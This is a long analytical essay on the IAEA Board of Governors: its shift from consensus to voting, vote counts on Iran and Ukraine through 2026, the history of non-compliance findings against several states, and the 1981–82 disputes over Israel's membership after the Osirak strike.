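Consensus can also cause long delays, as it did in the developing countries' 22-year campaign for more elected seats. It also weakens wording, because the easiest way to satisfy an objector is often to remove or blur the disputed phrase. But voting does not guarantee a sharper text. The resolution on Ukraine's power grid went to a vote, and its wording was still milder than that of earlier resolutions, according to Babel's *Reuters* (2026), a Ukrainian news site's summary of a Reuters report.

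Members disagree about whether consensus is ever required. Australia plans to acquire nuclear-powered submarines with help from the United Kingdom and the United States, and the IAEA must work out how to apply safeguards to the submarines' fuel. Some states want an open discussion among all interested members to produce an agreed solution for the Board to approve. The three partners want Australia to negotiate with the Secretariat and then bring the result to the Board.

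Tariq Rauf, who became the IAEA's head of verification and security policy in 2002, took notes at a meeting on the subject in July 2024. In *Is the IAEA Board up to the job* (2024), he reports that the United States rejected the claim that the Board had always developed new safeguards approaches by consensus. The disagreement matters because a small group of opponents could hold up an arrangement that needed consensus, but not one that needed only a simple majority.

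According to the Carnegie Endowment (2010), a US think tank, the Board made nearly all its decisions by consensus for decades, but this broke down during the 2000s. It emphasizes the split between advanced nuclear states and the Non-Aligned Movement, which opened a Vienna chapter in 2003 and began to demand more influence over the agency's decisions. Rauf traces the trouble back to the disputes over Iraq's nuclear programme after the 1991 Gulf War, and thinks it worsened when Iran's undeclared enrichment work came to light in August 2002. The two explanations overlap in time, so we can't tell from the dates alone which mattered more. The Board also voted on some decisions in its early years. The Soviet Union complained in 1961 about an "automatic voting majority", which would have made little sense if the members had settled everything by consensus.

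### How often the Board votes

Fyhr writes that the Board now votes more often than it used to, but gives no figures. Press reports provide a short count of votes from November 2024 to September 2026. The count may be incomplete, because the Board meets in private and most of the numbers come from diplomats who spoke anonymously.

*UN nuclear watchdog passes resolution against Iran*, an AFP report published by Virgin Radio Dubai, covers the first vote, and the news site Kumasi.city covers the second. The November 2025 count comes from the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, and the March 2026 count comes from Babel. The Times of Israel's *IAEA board demands Iran report uranium stocks, grant inspectors access to facilities* gives the June 2026 result. The last count comes from ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026).

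| Date | Subject | Yes | No | Abstained | Did not vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Iran | 19 | 3 | 12 | 1 |
| June 2025 | Iran | 19 | 3 | 11 | 2 |
| November 2025 | Iran | 19 | 3 | 12 | 1 |
| March 2026 | Ukraine | 20 | 4 | 10 | 1 |
| June 2026 | Iran | 21 | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| September 2026 | Iran | 23 | 3 | 8 | 1 |

All six votes concerned Iran or Ukraine. According to Murphy, the March 2026 resolution was the seventh on Ukraine since Russia's full-scale invasion four years earlier.

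Most governments that did not support a resolution abstained, and very few voted no. Russia and China voted against the Iran resolutions, joined by Burkina Faso in November 2024 and June 2025 and by Niger in 2026.

The Board had the same members for the last four votes, so changes in membership cannot explain the different results. Between November 2025 and September 2026, support for the Iran resolutions rose from 19 to 23 and abstentions fell from 12 to eight, while the number of no votes stayed at three. That is a net shift of four governments from abstaining to voting yes. Iran's continued refusal to admit inspectors to the bombed sites may have persuaded them, but the reports do not say which governments moved or why.

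The Ukraine vote shows that the United States can lose. It opposed a Ukraine resolution for the first time, alongside Russia, China and Niger, but the Board adopted the text with 20 votes in favor. The other Western governors had only 14 votes, so at least six of the 20 came from non-Western governors.

### The vote of 9 September 2026

When the Board reported Iran to the Security Council, 23 governors voted yes, three voted no and eight abstained. Another governor could not vote because their government was behind on its payments to the agency. Only the 26 yes and no votes counted, and 88 percent of them were in favour.

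With three votes against, the sponsors needed only four in favour. The other 27 governors who were entitled to vote could all have abstained, and the 4–3 result would have had the same legal effect as 23–3.

If the eight abstainers had voted no, the resolution would still have passed by 23 to 11. To defeat it, six of the 23 supporters would also have had to change sides, producing a 17–17 tie. If the Board had required two-thirds, 23 votes out of 34 would have been just enough.

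The sponsors did, however, need other governors to attend, because the quorum is 24 and only 23 governors voted yes. If the other 12 had left the room, the Board could not have taken the decision. The same is true of all six votes in the table, since the supporters alone never made up a quorum. Opponents would find such a walkout hard to organize, because every government that had abstained would have to join it.

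Sponsors seek votes well beyond the legal minimum because a narrow result is easier to attack. After the June 2026 resolution passed by 21 to 3, Iran's mission in Vienna called it a "shaky vote", according to *Iran vows to protect own rights against ‘flawed’ IAEA resolution* in the state newspaper Iran Daily. The mission had some basis for this, since only 60 percent of the Board's 35 members voted for the resolution.

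A large number of yes votes was especially useful in September because the resolution was going to the Security Council, where Russia and China could veto any action. The sponsors therefore had more to gain from political pressure than from a legal order. According to the Arms Control Association, the US ambassador hoped the Council's discussion would show "the collective will of the broader international community". That would have been hard to argue if the resolution had passed 4–3, or with only Western governments voting yes.

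### Why governments abstain

Both sides in a dispute try to influence the instructions that capitals send to their governors. Before the November 2024 vote, the United States and its European allies sought support from Board members. Iran International reported that Iran's foreign minister called his counterparts in Algeria, Bangladesh, Brazil, Burkina Faso, Pakistan and South Africa to warn them against the resolution. Of those six governments, only Burkina Faso voted against it.

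An abstention gives each side part of what it wants, since it counts neither for nor against the resolution. A government may abstain to protect good relations with both Washington and Tehran, or to avoid breaking openly with other members of the Non-Aligned Movement. Others may accept the inspectors' findings but think a resolution badly timed. Abstentions are therefore poor evidence of what a government thinks about the facts of a case.

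Sponsors sometimes object even to abstentions. Rauf writes that after one Board Chair's delegation abstained on a safeguards resolution, severe outside pressure on their government led to the Chair losing the post. On another occasion, several ambassadors told Rauf that they faced threats to their careers if they did not vote for a safeguards agreement with a state outside the NPT. Rauf names none of the people involved, so these accounts are hard to check. But they fit the voting arithmetic, which gives sponsors reasons to try to win over every abstainer even when they are certain to win the vote.

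### Building a majority on the 2026–27 Board

The Board that took office after the September 2026 General Conference includes 16 governors from states that usually support inspection resolutions. They represent eleven European countries, the United States, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and Japan. Russia and China have one seat each. The other 17 governors come from Latin America (six), Africa (five), the Middle East and South Asia (four) and South East Asia (two).

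Suppose the 16 Western-aligned governors sponsor a resolution that Russia and China oppose. With two more supporters they would have 18 votes, a majority even if everyone else voted no. Without those two, they could still win unless Russia and China persuaded at least 14 of the other 17 governors to vote no, which would force a tie and block the resolution. If four of the 17 abstained, the resolution would pass with only the 16 Western-aligned votes.

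The sponsors would probably still look for more votes. They would need seven of the 17 to match the September 2026 total. The six Latin American governors and the Philippines would be enough, for example. Niger has opposed all three resolutions put to a vote in 2026, so the sponsors would be unwise to count on its support.

The 17 governors could also form a majority with Russia and China. Together they have 19 votes, enough to pass a resolution on technical assistance, for example, even if all 16 Western-aligned members voted against it. The resolution would still pass 17 to 16 if two of the 19 abstained, but a third abstention would produce a tie and defeat it. Frequent abstention therefore helps the more united side. On inspections that has usually been the Western side, although the US vote on Ukraine shows that its unity depends on the subject.

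When a decision needs two-thirds, either side can block it, and neither can pass it without help. Twelve no votes are always enough to block, because they leave at most 23 governors to vote yes and the proposal would need 24. The Western-aligned governors have enough votes to block alone, as do the other 17, but Russia and China would need ten allies. Because each side can block the other, there is reason to negotiate an agreed budget before anyone calls a vote.

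### Whether consensus survives in routine business

Rauf describes a Board prone to factional arguments that sometimes border on diatribes. The voting record supports part of this description. The six votes in the table took place over a period of nine regular meetings, so a governor can now expect a vote at most regular meetings.

A typical meeting also covers many subjects that none of the six votes concerned, including radiation medicine, technical cooperation, applications for membership and new safeguards agreements. The Ukraine resolution dealt with nuclear safety, but only with the danger posed to it by attacks in the war. The budget custom was still in place when Fyhr wrote in 2024. In a speech a year later, Ghana's ambassador credited two colleagues, from South Africa and Ireland, with leading the discussions on the 2026–27 budget. The ambassador also praised a Swiss proposal for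 running meetings more efficiently, which had won wide support among the governors.

Members can also object to a decision without trying to block it, as the European Union did in June 2026 over Russia's designated seat.

Voting thus appears to have replaced consensus on a few security disputes, while the Board still usually decides routine business by agreement. The evidence for routine business is thinner because it comes mainly from diplomats who take part, and journalists have little reason to report decisions nobody objected to.

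There are signs of trouble beyond the security disputes, though in the General Conference rather than the Board. According to Iran's mission, Iran won a seat on the General Committee, which helps run the Conference, at the September 2026 session despite US efforts to prevent it. PressTV, an Iranian state outlet, reported this account in *Iran wins IAEA General Committee seat* (2026).

The same session failed to agree on any of its five traditional resolutions, according to Russia's mission in Vienna, quoted in RIA Novosti's *Генконференция МАГАТЭ в этом году не приняла ни одной из пяти резолюций* (2026). These resolutions normally set priorities for the Secretariat's work on safety, security, safeguards, technical cooperation and peaceful uses of nuclear energy. Delegates finished about 20 hours earlier in the week than in 2025, when they negotiated until early Saturday morning.

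## Finding a member in breach: Iran and the cases before it

Since 1991 the Board of Governors has reported six states to the UN Security Council for breaking their safeguards agreements: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. It has reported Iran twice. In 2004 and 2005 it also discussed South Korea and Egypt, which had both failed to declare nuclear work to the IAEA, but it made no finding against either. Article XII.C of the Statute applied to all eight states.

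### The steps in Article XII.C

*Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* (Goldschmidt 2009) describes three steps for the Board to take once it has received the inspectors' report through the Director General. The Board formally finds the state in breach, calls on it to remedy the breach, and reports the breach to the Security Council, the UN General Assembly and all IAEA members. It can take these steps together or one at a time. Goldschmidt headed the IAEA's safeguards department during the early investigation of Iran.

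Article XII.C was written for a "recipient State", meaning one that received material or help from the agency, but governments now apply it to every safeguards agreement.

Officials use their judgement well before a case reaches the Board. An inspector who finds something wrong usually tries to resolve it on the spot with the plant's operator. If that fails, the matter goes up to the head of the safeguards department, who decides whether the case is credible enough to take to the Director General. Findlay (2015), in *Proliferation Alert! The IAEA and Non-Compliance Reporting*, points out that the Statute does not mention the post of safeguards head.

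In North Korea's case, the nuclear material inspectors detected differed by only 60 grams from what the country had reported. Their department normally treated a difference as a discrepancy only if it exceeded 100 grams, and its staff argued about the case before telling the Director General. The Director General can also try to settle a problem with the government before reporting it to the Board. Since 2003 the Secretariat has not felt bound to use the word "non-compliance" in its reports, which leaves that judgement to the Board.

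Goldschmidt accepts that the Board need not make a finding, even after the Director General has reported a legal breach, if the governors think the circumstances do not warrant one. Once the Board has made a finding, it must report it to the Security Council, but the Statute sets no deadline and the Board can word the report as it likes. The IAEA's lawyers dislike the common term "referral" because the Board informs the Council without handing over the case.

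### What counts as non-compliance

Governments have never agreed on a definition of non-compliance. The word does not appear in the NPT or in the model for comprehensive safeguards agreements, which cover all of a state's nuclear material. Under paragraph 19 of the model, the Board may report a state when inspectors cannot rule out that some of its nuclear material has gone into weapons.

In *IAEA safeguards*, Carlson (2022) traces this wording to the committee that negotiated the model agreement, whose members doubted that inspectors could ever prove diversion. The Board can therefore act without proof that a state is making a bomb, but it must first give the state "every reasonable opportunity" to reassure the Board.

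Lawyers also disagree about the word "may" in that paragraph. Findlay thinks it gives the Board more discretion than the "shall" in the Statute. Carlson reads it as permission to act on strong suspicion, and thinks the Board must still report every case in which it makes a finding.

Carlson defines non-compliance as a breach serious enough to concern the Security Council. It can be diversion or a refusal to cooperate, such as blocking a special inspection or ignoring a Board demand for "essential and urgent" action. Failure to declare material is less clear-cut, and Carlson would presume the worst until the state explained itself, but would accept explanations such as poor training or a weak national regulator. Goldschmidt is stricter and counts a failure to declare as non-compliance if it went on for a long time or the state deliberately concealed it.

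Goldschmidt also proposed that the Board treat any special report by the Director General on a single state as a report of non-compliance, unless the Director General explicitly says otherwise. Findlay opposes automatic rules because the hard cases are ambiguous and governments would argue over how any definition applied to them. Findlay is probably right, but Goldschmidt's rule would have put more pressure on the Board to explain why it did not find some states in non-compliance.

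### The states the Board reported and the two it did not

| State | Year | What it had done | Board's decision | Yes–no–abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | 1991 | Run a secret weapons programme | Finding, reported to the Council | 31–1–3 |
| Romania | 1992 | Secretly separated about 100 milligrams of plutonium in 1985 | Chair's statement, reported "for information purposes" | No vote |
| North Korea | 1993 | Given a false account of its plutonium and refused a special inspection | Finding, reported | 28–2–4 |
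| Libya | 2004 | Run a secret weapons programme | Finding, reported "for information purposes only" | No vote |
| South Korea | 2004 | Hidden enrichment and plutonium experiments | Chair's conclusion, no finding | No vote |
| Egypt | 2005 | Failed to declare nuclear material, experiments and facilities | Chair's conclusion, no finding | No vote |
| Iran | 2005 | Concealed enrichment and other nuclear work | Finding, reported in 2006 | 22–1–12 |
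| Syria | 2011 | Built an undeclared reactor, which Israel bombed in 2007 | Finding, reported | 17–6–11 |

Iraq was the easiest case. Three months before the Board met, the Security Council had ordered Iraq to give up its weapons programmes, and all five permanent members sponsored the Board's resolution. Iraq, which had a seat on the Board, cast the only vote against.

Romania's breach was tiny. After Nicolae Ceaușescu fell, the new government discovered plutonium work done under his rule and asked the IAEA to inspect it. Mohamed ElBaradei, who later became Director General, wrote that the government wanted to discredit Ceaușescu.

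Libya's breach was far more serious, but Libya had admitted its weapons programme and agreed to give it up. The report to the Security Council did it no harm. Within four years the United States had stopped applying a sanctions law to Libya and taken it off the list of state sponsors of terrorism, and Libya had joined the Council as an elected member.

South Korean scientists had enriched uranium and separated plutonium, the two ways to make material for a bomb, though only on a laboratory scale. The Director General called the failure to report this work a matter of "serious concern". Egypt had failed to declare uranium metal and other material, experiments with small amounts of irradiated uranium and thorium, and design information for two facilities. In both cases the Board's chair summed up the discussion and encouraged the state to keep cooperating.

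It is hard to find a principle that explains why the Board did not find these two countries in breach. Carlson points to poor oversight in both, which makes a deliberate weapons effort less likely. The quantities were also small, and South Korea came forward voluntarily. But Romania had also come forward voluntarily with a small quantity, and nobody suspected its new government of wanting a bomb. Goldschmidt thinks politics influenced the South Korean decision. The Libyan case supports this view, because only eight months earlier the Board had reported Libya, a cooperative state, without punishing it.

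Support for finding a member in breach fell with each vote, from 31 governors in Iraq's case to 17 in Syria's. Findlay takes this as evidence that the Board was becoming more politicized. Differences between the cases may explain part of the decline. Iraq had just lost a war, and inspectors there had unusually wide powers. In Syria, inspectors were investigating a building that had been in ruins for almost four years.

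The Statute has no procedure for declaring that a state is back in compliance. The Security Council ended the IAEA's special mandate in Iraq in 2007 without settling the point. An IAEA lawyer reportedly told US officials two years later that there was no set process, and in 2010 the Director General simply wrote to the Council praising Iraq's cooperation. Syria's case lasted 15 years and was still open when the government responsible fell. Grossi told the General Conference in September 2026 that the outstanding questions from the Assad era were now resolved, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *UAEA Başkanı Grossi, küresel nükleer silahlanmaya karşı uyarıda bulundu*.

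### Iran from 2003 to 2006

In November 2003, about a year after Iran's undeclared enrichment work came to light, the Director General reported that Iran had concealed many of its nuclear activities and breached its obligation to comply with its safeguards agreement. He used nearly the same words about Libya in February 2004. The Board found Libya in non-compliance the next month, but it didn't make that finding about Iran until almost two years after the November 2003 report.

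Goldschmidt attributes the delay mainly to a deal Iran made with France, Germany and the United Kingdom. Their foreign ministers visited Tehran on 21 October 2003, and Iran agreed to suspend enrichment and sign the Additional Protocol. The ministers replied that if Iran did so, the IAEA Board should be able to resolve the immediate situation. Iran understood this to mean that the three countries would not seek a report to the Security Council that November, and it signed the protocol in December. By holding back a report that the evidence would have justified, the Europeans obtained more access for inspectors than Iran's basic agreement required.

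The arrangement collapsed in August 2005, when Iran restarted a plant that prepares uranium for enrichment. On 24 September the Board found Iran in non-compliance but postponed the report, promising to address its "timing and content" later. It sent the report in February 2006, which is why Carlson lists the case under that year.

Iran argued that the report had no legal basis, because the inspectors had never concluded that there was "non-compliance". Goldschmidt rejects this. The Director General had not used the word about Libya either, and under Article XII.C the Board makes the finding.

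### Fourteen votes on Iran

The Board adopted its first Iran resolutions, in 2003 and 2004, without a vote. It has voted on 14 since then.

| Date | What the Board decided or demanded | Yes | No | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 September 2005 | Found non-compliance, postponed the report | 22 | 1 | 12 |
| 4 February 2006 | Reported Iran to the Security Council | 27 | 3 | 5 |
| 27 November 2009 | Stop building a concealed enrichment plant at Fordow | 25 | 3 | 6 |
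| 18 November 2011 | Answer questions about possible weapons work | 32 | 2 | 1 |
| 13 September 2012 | Cooperate on those questions without delay | 31 | 1 | 3 |
| 19 June 2020 | Let inspectors into two undeclared sites | 25 | 2 | 7 |
| 8 June 2022 | Explain uranium traces at undeclared sites | 30 | 2 | 3 |
| 17 November 2022 | Explain the traces and give access as a matter of urgency | 26 | 2 | 5 |
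| 5 June 2024 | Cooperate on the same questions | 20 | 2 | 12 |
| 21 November 2024 | Cooperate; Director General to write a full assessment | 19 | 3 | 12 |
| 12 June 2025 | Found non-compliance, postponed the report | 19 | 3 | 11 |
| 20 November 2025 | Account for enriched uranium and admit inspectors | 19 | 3 | 12 |
| 10 June 2026 | Give complete information and access | 21 | 3 | 10 |
| 9 September 2026 | Reported Iran to the Security Council | 23 | 3 | 8 |

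The gap between 2012 and 2020 reflects the nuclear deal that Iran reached with six world powers and the European Union in July 2015. The Board closed its inquiry into Iran's past weapons work that December, again without a vote. The United States left the deal in 2018, and a year later inspectors began asking about uranium traces at places Iran had never declared.

Support peaked at 32 votes in 2011, fell to 19 by the end of 2024 and then partly recovered. There were never more than three votes against. The Board's membership changes every year, so a difference of two or three votes may mean little, but the fall from 30 votes in June 2022 to 20 two years later is harder to explain that way.

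Russia and China abstained in 2005, voted for all four resolutions on Iran from 2006 to 2012, and have voted against every one since 2020. When they voted in favor, they were negotiating with Iran alongside the United States and the Europeans, so the Board's resolutions supported a policy they shared. Their votes probably influenced other governments too, since a state that wants good relations with both sides can vote yes more easily when they agree.

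In both 2005–06 and 2025–26, more Board members voted to report Iran than had voted to find it in breach. Votes in favour rose from 22 to 27 the first time and from 19 to 23 the second. Some governments may have disliked the finding but accepted that, once the Board had made it, the Statute required a report.

### The finding of 12 June 2025

The second finding was based on a Director General's report of 31 May, the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran (GOV/2025/25)* (2025). The Secretariat had concluded that Iran used undeclared nuclear material at three sites, Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad. These belonged to an organized secret programme that ran until the early 2000s. Iran had stored material or contaminated equipment from the programme at Turquzabad from 2009 to 2018, then removed it, and inspectors did not know where it had gone.

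In its 2025 resolution, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran*, the IAEA Board gave three legal grounds for concern. It found that Iran's failures to cooperate since 2019 constituted non-compliance under Article XII.C. It also found that the agency could not verify that there had been no diversion, the test in paragraph 19 of the model agreement. Finally, it found that the Director General's inability to give assurances about the programme raised questions for the Security Council. Under Article III of the Statute, the Board can notify the Council of such questions even without a breach.

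The governors found that Iran had refused to explain past activities, which fits Carlson's second kind of non-compliance. They did not find that it was building a weapon. They had laid the basis for the finding by repeatedly calling for "essential and urgent" action, the wording that the model agreement uses for demands a state must meet without delay.

While the United States and Iran were holding talks, the Board postponed the report, using almost the same sentence about "timing and content" as in 2005. DW reported that Iran responded by announcing a new enrichment site and better centrifuges (the machines that enrich uranium) at Fordow.

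The Board made this finding in June 2025. The Arms Control Association dates it to June 2026 and attributes it to Iran's refusal to let inspectors into bombed sites, but the Board "finds" non-compliance in its 2025 resolution and only "recalls" it in the 2026 one, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). The date matters because Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites the day after the 2025 vote, so the original breach could not have been a response to the bombing.

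### Inspections after the strikes

The June 2025 strikes destroyed or badly damaged Iran's three known working enrichment plants. Before them, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent, close to the roughly 90 percent used in weapons. By the agency's measure, that would be enough for ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. The IAEA believes more than 200 kg remains at one site, according to The Jerusalem Post, but inspectors have not been able to check.

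Iran and the IAEA then agreed on a process for resuming inspections at the bombed sites. On 20 November 2025 the Board adopted another resolution with the same title as June's, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). It demanded precise information about the uranium and asked the Director General to send the quarterly Iran reports to the Security Council as well. The Arms Control Association reported that Iran responded by cancelling the inspection agreement.

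A new war with the United States and Israel began on 28 February 2026. *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council* (Gauquelin and Zappei, 2026) reports that strikes in this war also hit nuclear sites, although none was on the scale of June 2025. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors, and by mid-September they had made only one visit in more than six months, to the undamaged Bushehr power plant in June.

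The June 2026 resolution gave Iran another chance to provide information and access. In the next three months, Iran gave the agency no information about any declared facility or material, according to a joint Western statement in the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026). Inspectors did not know the exact location of a fourth enrichment plant that Iran had declared at Isfahan.

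In September the Board sent the Security Council the report it had postponed for 15 months. The Council learned little that was new, because it had been receiving the Director General's reports since the previous November.

The bombed sites were still closed to inspectors when the Board met again two months later. Grossi told the governors that the only inspections since September had been at Bushehr, according to The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*. The four Western sponsors accused Iran of "stonewalling". Iran answered that the attacks had made normal inspections impossible.

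### The case that safeguards must bind

The United States, France, Germany and the United Kingdom argued for the September resolution in a joint statement, the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026). They said that Iran had accepted safeguards as a legal obligation and could not suspend them on its own, and that the Statute required the Board to report a finding. They also said that if the Board kept waiting, other states would learn that they could ignore inspectors without consequence.

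The argument about Iran's duties is strong. The finding predates the strikes, and danger at a site does not explain a refusal to provide written information. If a state cannot safely admit inspectors, the model agreement also requires the state and the agency to promptly arrange another way to do the work. Carlson wrote in 2022 that nobody had ever used this provision. The IAEA has repeatedly told the Board that no technical or safety reason now prevents access.

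The sponsors' argument that the Statute required the Board to report is weaker. By their own account, the Board put off this "mandatory" report at five meetings, in June, September and November 2025 and in March and June 2026, each time to give Iran an opportunity to change course. In Ynet's *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation* (2026), a senior Western diplomat described the aim of the June 2026 resolution as keeping "diplomatic pressure" on Iran. The Board had used its discretion in the same way in 2003. Bargaining over a report may be sensible, but after doing so for a year the sponsors cannot easily claim that the Statute left them no choice.

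South Korea and Egypt are another problem for the Western case. If any serious failure to declare nuclear work is a breach, the Board should have found them in breach too. Western governments can reply that, unlike Iran, neither state spent years refusing to answer questions. That is a good reason to treat Iran more severely, but it does not explain why the Board did not find the other two in breach.

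### The case that the Board is a tool of pressure

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, called the September resolution a "political tool" that had damaged confidence in the IAEA's impartiality. Iran, Russia and China objected in their joint statement that the decision risked politicizing "what should fundamentally remain a technical matter".

An Iranian foreign ministry spokesperson denied that Iran had been in non-compliance and argued that the alleged violations resulted from the attacks, according to IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026). The attacks could account for the closed sites, but not for the unexplained uranium traces, which inspectors had been asking about since 2019.

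The text of Article XII.C also contradicts the claim that the report lacks a legal basis. Its drafters left the finding to a board of governments, so the Statute never provided for a purely technical process. Russia and China accepted this when they voted to report Iran in 2006. The Statute is the same today, though their relations with the West and with Iran have changed.

The complaint about selective treatment is better supported. The Board reported Romania over a trace of plutonium but did not report South Korea, and neither its November 2025 nor its June 2026 resolution mentioned the attacks on Iran. Selectivity does not make the finding against Iran wrong, but it helps Iran persuade other governments that the Board applies its rules differently depending on who is accused.

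In November 2026 Iran also objected that it had no solid guarantee that information from inspections would not help to plan further attacks. This practical objection is harder to dismiss, because the United States sits on the Board and receives its reports while it is at war with Iran. The safeguards system depends on states giving inspectors exact locations and quantities, and there is no obvious solution for a state that expects a Board member's air force to use that information against it.

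### What Iran did after each vote

Iran has usually responded to resolutions by cooperating less or enriching more. After the 2006 report it stopped applying the Additional Protocol, which it had signed but never ratified. Two days after the 2009 vote, its government approved plans for ten more enrichment plants. The questions about weapons work remained open after the votes of 2011 and 2012, until the 2015 deal.

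The 2020 resolution is the main exception. Iran refused at first, but after Grossi visited Tehran that August, it let inspectors into both sites they had asked to see. The demand was narrow, and Iran could meet it without giving up any part of its current programme.

The Board's later demands had worse results. Iran removed 27 of the agency's cameras after the June 2022 vote and began enriching uranium to 60 percent at Fordow after the November vote. It responded to both 2024 resolutions by adding centrifuges. In June 2025 it announced a new enrichment site, and that November it cancelled its inspection agreement with the agency.

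This sequence gives little support to the idea that a resolution by itself brings a state back into compliance. Libya and Romania cooperated because their governments had already decided to before the Board acted. But the sequence does not prove that the votes made things worse, because the Board tends to vote when a dispute is already deteriorating, and Iran may have planned some of its steps anyway and announced them as retaliation.

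Postponing a report to the Security Council has not worked reliably either. It helped in 2003, when Iran wanted to avoid the Council and the Europeans could offer to keep its case out of the Council. By 2026 the threat of a report was much weaker, because UN sanctions on Iran had already returned in September 2025 through a separate procedure, and Russia and China could veto any new ones.

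## Israel before the Board and the General Conference

Israel belongs to the IAEA but has never joined the NPT, so inspectors check only the few sites and items it has agreed to place under safeguards. Most outside experts believe it has nuclear weapons, which it neither confirms nor denies. Davenport, in *IAEA Members Reject Israel Resolution*, put the number at about 80 warheads in 2013. Israel belongs to no area group, so it has no vote on the Board. Other members have challenged it over its nuclear programme and its attacks on nuclear sites in Iraq and Iran.

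### The 1981 attack on Iraq's reactor

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft bombed Osirak, a research reactor near Baghdad that was under IAEA safeguards. Israel later told the General Conference that Iraq had been about to produce nuclear bombs, mainly for use against Israel.

The Board condemned the attack five days later by 29 votes to 2. Canada and the United States voted against, and Australia, Sweden and Switzerland abstained, according to the document collection *Consideration of the Military Attack on the Iraqi Nuclear Research Center* (1981). In its resolution, the IAEA's *Military Attack on Iraqi Nuclear Research Centre* (1981), the Board noted the Director General's statement that Iraq had met its safeguards obligations and recommended that the General Conference cut off technical assistance to Israel and consider suspending its rights as a member.

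On 19 June the Security Council, including the United States, voted unanimously to condemn the attack. In *Resolution 487 (1981)*, the Council noted that the agency had found its safeguards in Iraq satisfactory. It also called on Israel to put its own nuclear facilities under safeguards, but imposed no sanctions.

Iraq wanted the General Conference to suspend Israel that September. A US State Department analysis, *Israel Escapes IAEA Suspension This Year* (1981), credits weeks of lobbying by Western countries with preventing this. The Conference instead adopted a compromise resolution, also titled *Military Attack on Iraqi Nuclear Research Centre* (1981). The resolution ended technical assistance to Israel at once, and the Conference agreed to consider suspension in 1982 if Israel had not complied with Resolution 487 by then.

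The compromise passed by 51 votes to 8, with 27 abstentions. Israel, the United States and six Latin American states voted against it. The ten members of the European Community abstained, but the IAEA's *Record of the Two Hundred and Thirty-Seventh Plenary Meeting* (1982) shows that they condemned the attack. Their own draft would have asked the Board not to consider new assistance to Israel for the time being. They objected mainly to the threat of suspension. The Statute allows suspension only for persistent violations of the Statute or of an agreement made under it, and does not oblige members to accept safeguards on all their facilities.

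### Five votes on 24 September 1982

Israel had not complied a year later, and its opponents moved to suspend it on the last morning of the 1982 General Conference. The IAEA's *Record of the Two Hundred and Forty-Fifth Plenary Meeting* (1983) gives both sides' legal arguments. The United States said that the attack had broken no specific article of the Statute, that a single attack could not be a "persistent" violation, and that the Board had recommended only that the Conference consider suspending Israel.

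Many opponents of suspension also appealed to universality, the idea that UN bodies should keep every state as a member. Belgium called the raid "international piracy and aggression" but feared that excluding one member would make it easier to exclude others. Iraq replied that the Statute does not mention universality, and that a rule against ever suspending a member would make the Statute's suspension clause meaningless. Iraq was right about the clause, but this argument did not answer the American point about persistence.

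The motion received 43 votes in favor and 27 against, four short of the two-thirds majority it needed. That afternoon Iraq proposed that the Conference reject Israel's credentials, the papers that entitle a delegation to sit at a session. This required only a simple majority. Iraq argued that Israel could not represent the people of territories it had annexed. The United States answered that the only proper question was whether the papers were in order, and that rejecting them would amount to suspending Israel without the required two-thirds majority.

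According to the IAEA's *Record of the Two Hundred and Forty-Sixth Plenary Meeting* (1983), the Conference's president, Siazon of the Philippines, announced a 40–40 tie, which meant that Iraq's proposal had failed. Madagascar's delegate then claimed to have been in the hall during the vote and asked to be recorded as voting yes.

Siazon consulted the agency's legal director, who advised counting the vote. The director cited a Board meeting at which a governor had returned before the end of a ballot and been allowed to vote. The United States objected that this time the president had already announced the result. Siazon acknowledged that the UN General Assembly accepted late votes only before the result was announced, but still ruled Madagascar's vote valid. The United States appealed to the Conference and lost.

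| Question | Yes | No | Abstained | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend Israel's rights | 43 | 27 | 16 | Failed (47 needed) |
| Reject Israel's credentials, as first announced | 40 | 40 | 6 | Failed |
| Overturn the ruling on Madagascar's vote | 37 | 40 | 9 | Failed |
| Reject Israel's credentials, with Madagascar's vote | 41 | 40 | 6 | Passed |
| Adopt the credentials report without Israel | 41 | 39 | 5 | Passed |

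Israel's opponents lost the morning vote on suspension with 43 votes and won the afternoon vote on credentials with 41. Turkey had supported suspension but abstained on credentials because it considered them a separate issue.

The appeal mattered as much as Madagascar's late vote. Ecuador, Mexico, Romania and Venezuela had voted against rejecting Israel's credentials, but they abstained on the appeal. If they had supported it, the appeal would have succeeded by 41 to 40 and the original tie would have stood. None of the four explained its abstention in the debate.

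The American objection to the late vote was sound. *On the Degradation of the Constitutional Environment of the United Nations*, a 1983 editorial in the *American Journal of International Law*, points out that UN delegations often correct their recorded votes, but that this does not change a result already announced. The legal director's precedent also involved a ballot that was still open. Morocco defended the outcome by arguing that the Conference had followed its own rules. Those rules let a simple majority decide an appeal, so they offered no protection against a bad ruling that a majority liked.

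### The American walkout and return

The United States, the United Kingdom and Italy announced they were leaving the session. Fifteen other countries joined the American walkout, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Nuclear walkout*. Israel lost little in practice, because it had already taken part in nearly the whole conference. The rejection expired when the session closed that evening, and Israel remained a member of the agency.

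The American response was much more damaging to the IAEA. The United States stopped taking part in the agency's work and suspended its payments, which made up about 26 percent of the budget. At a meeting in November 1982, US officials said they wanted to change the attitude of the Secretariat and of most member states. *IG on IAEA Reassessment* (1982), from the Bureau of Oceans and International Environmental and Scientific Affairs, records that they planned to stress the American role in fields such as nuclear safety as well as safeguards. They also told the British that the United States would not be back for that month's committee meeting on technical assistance.

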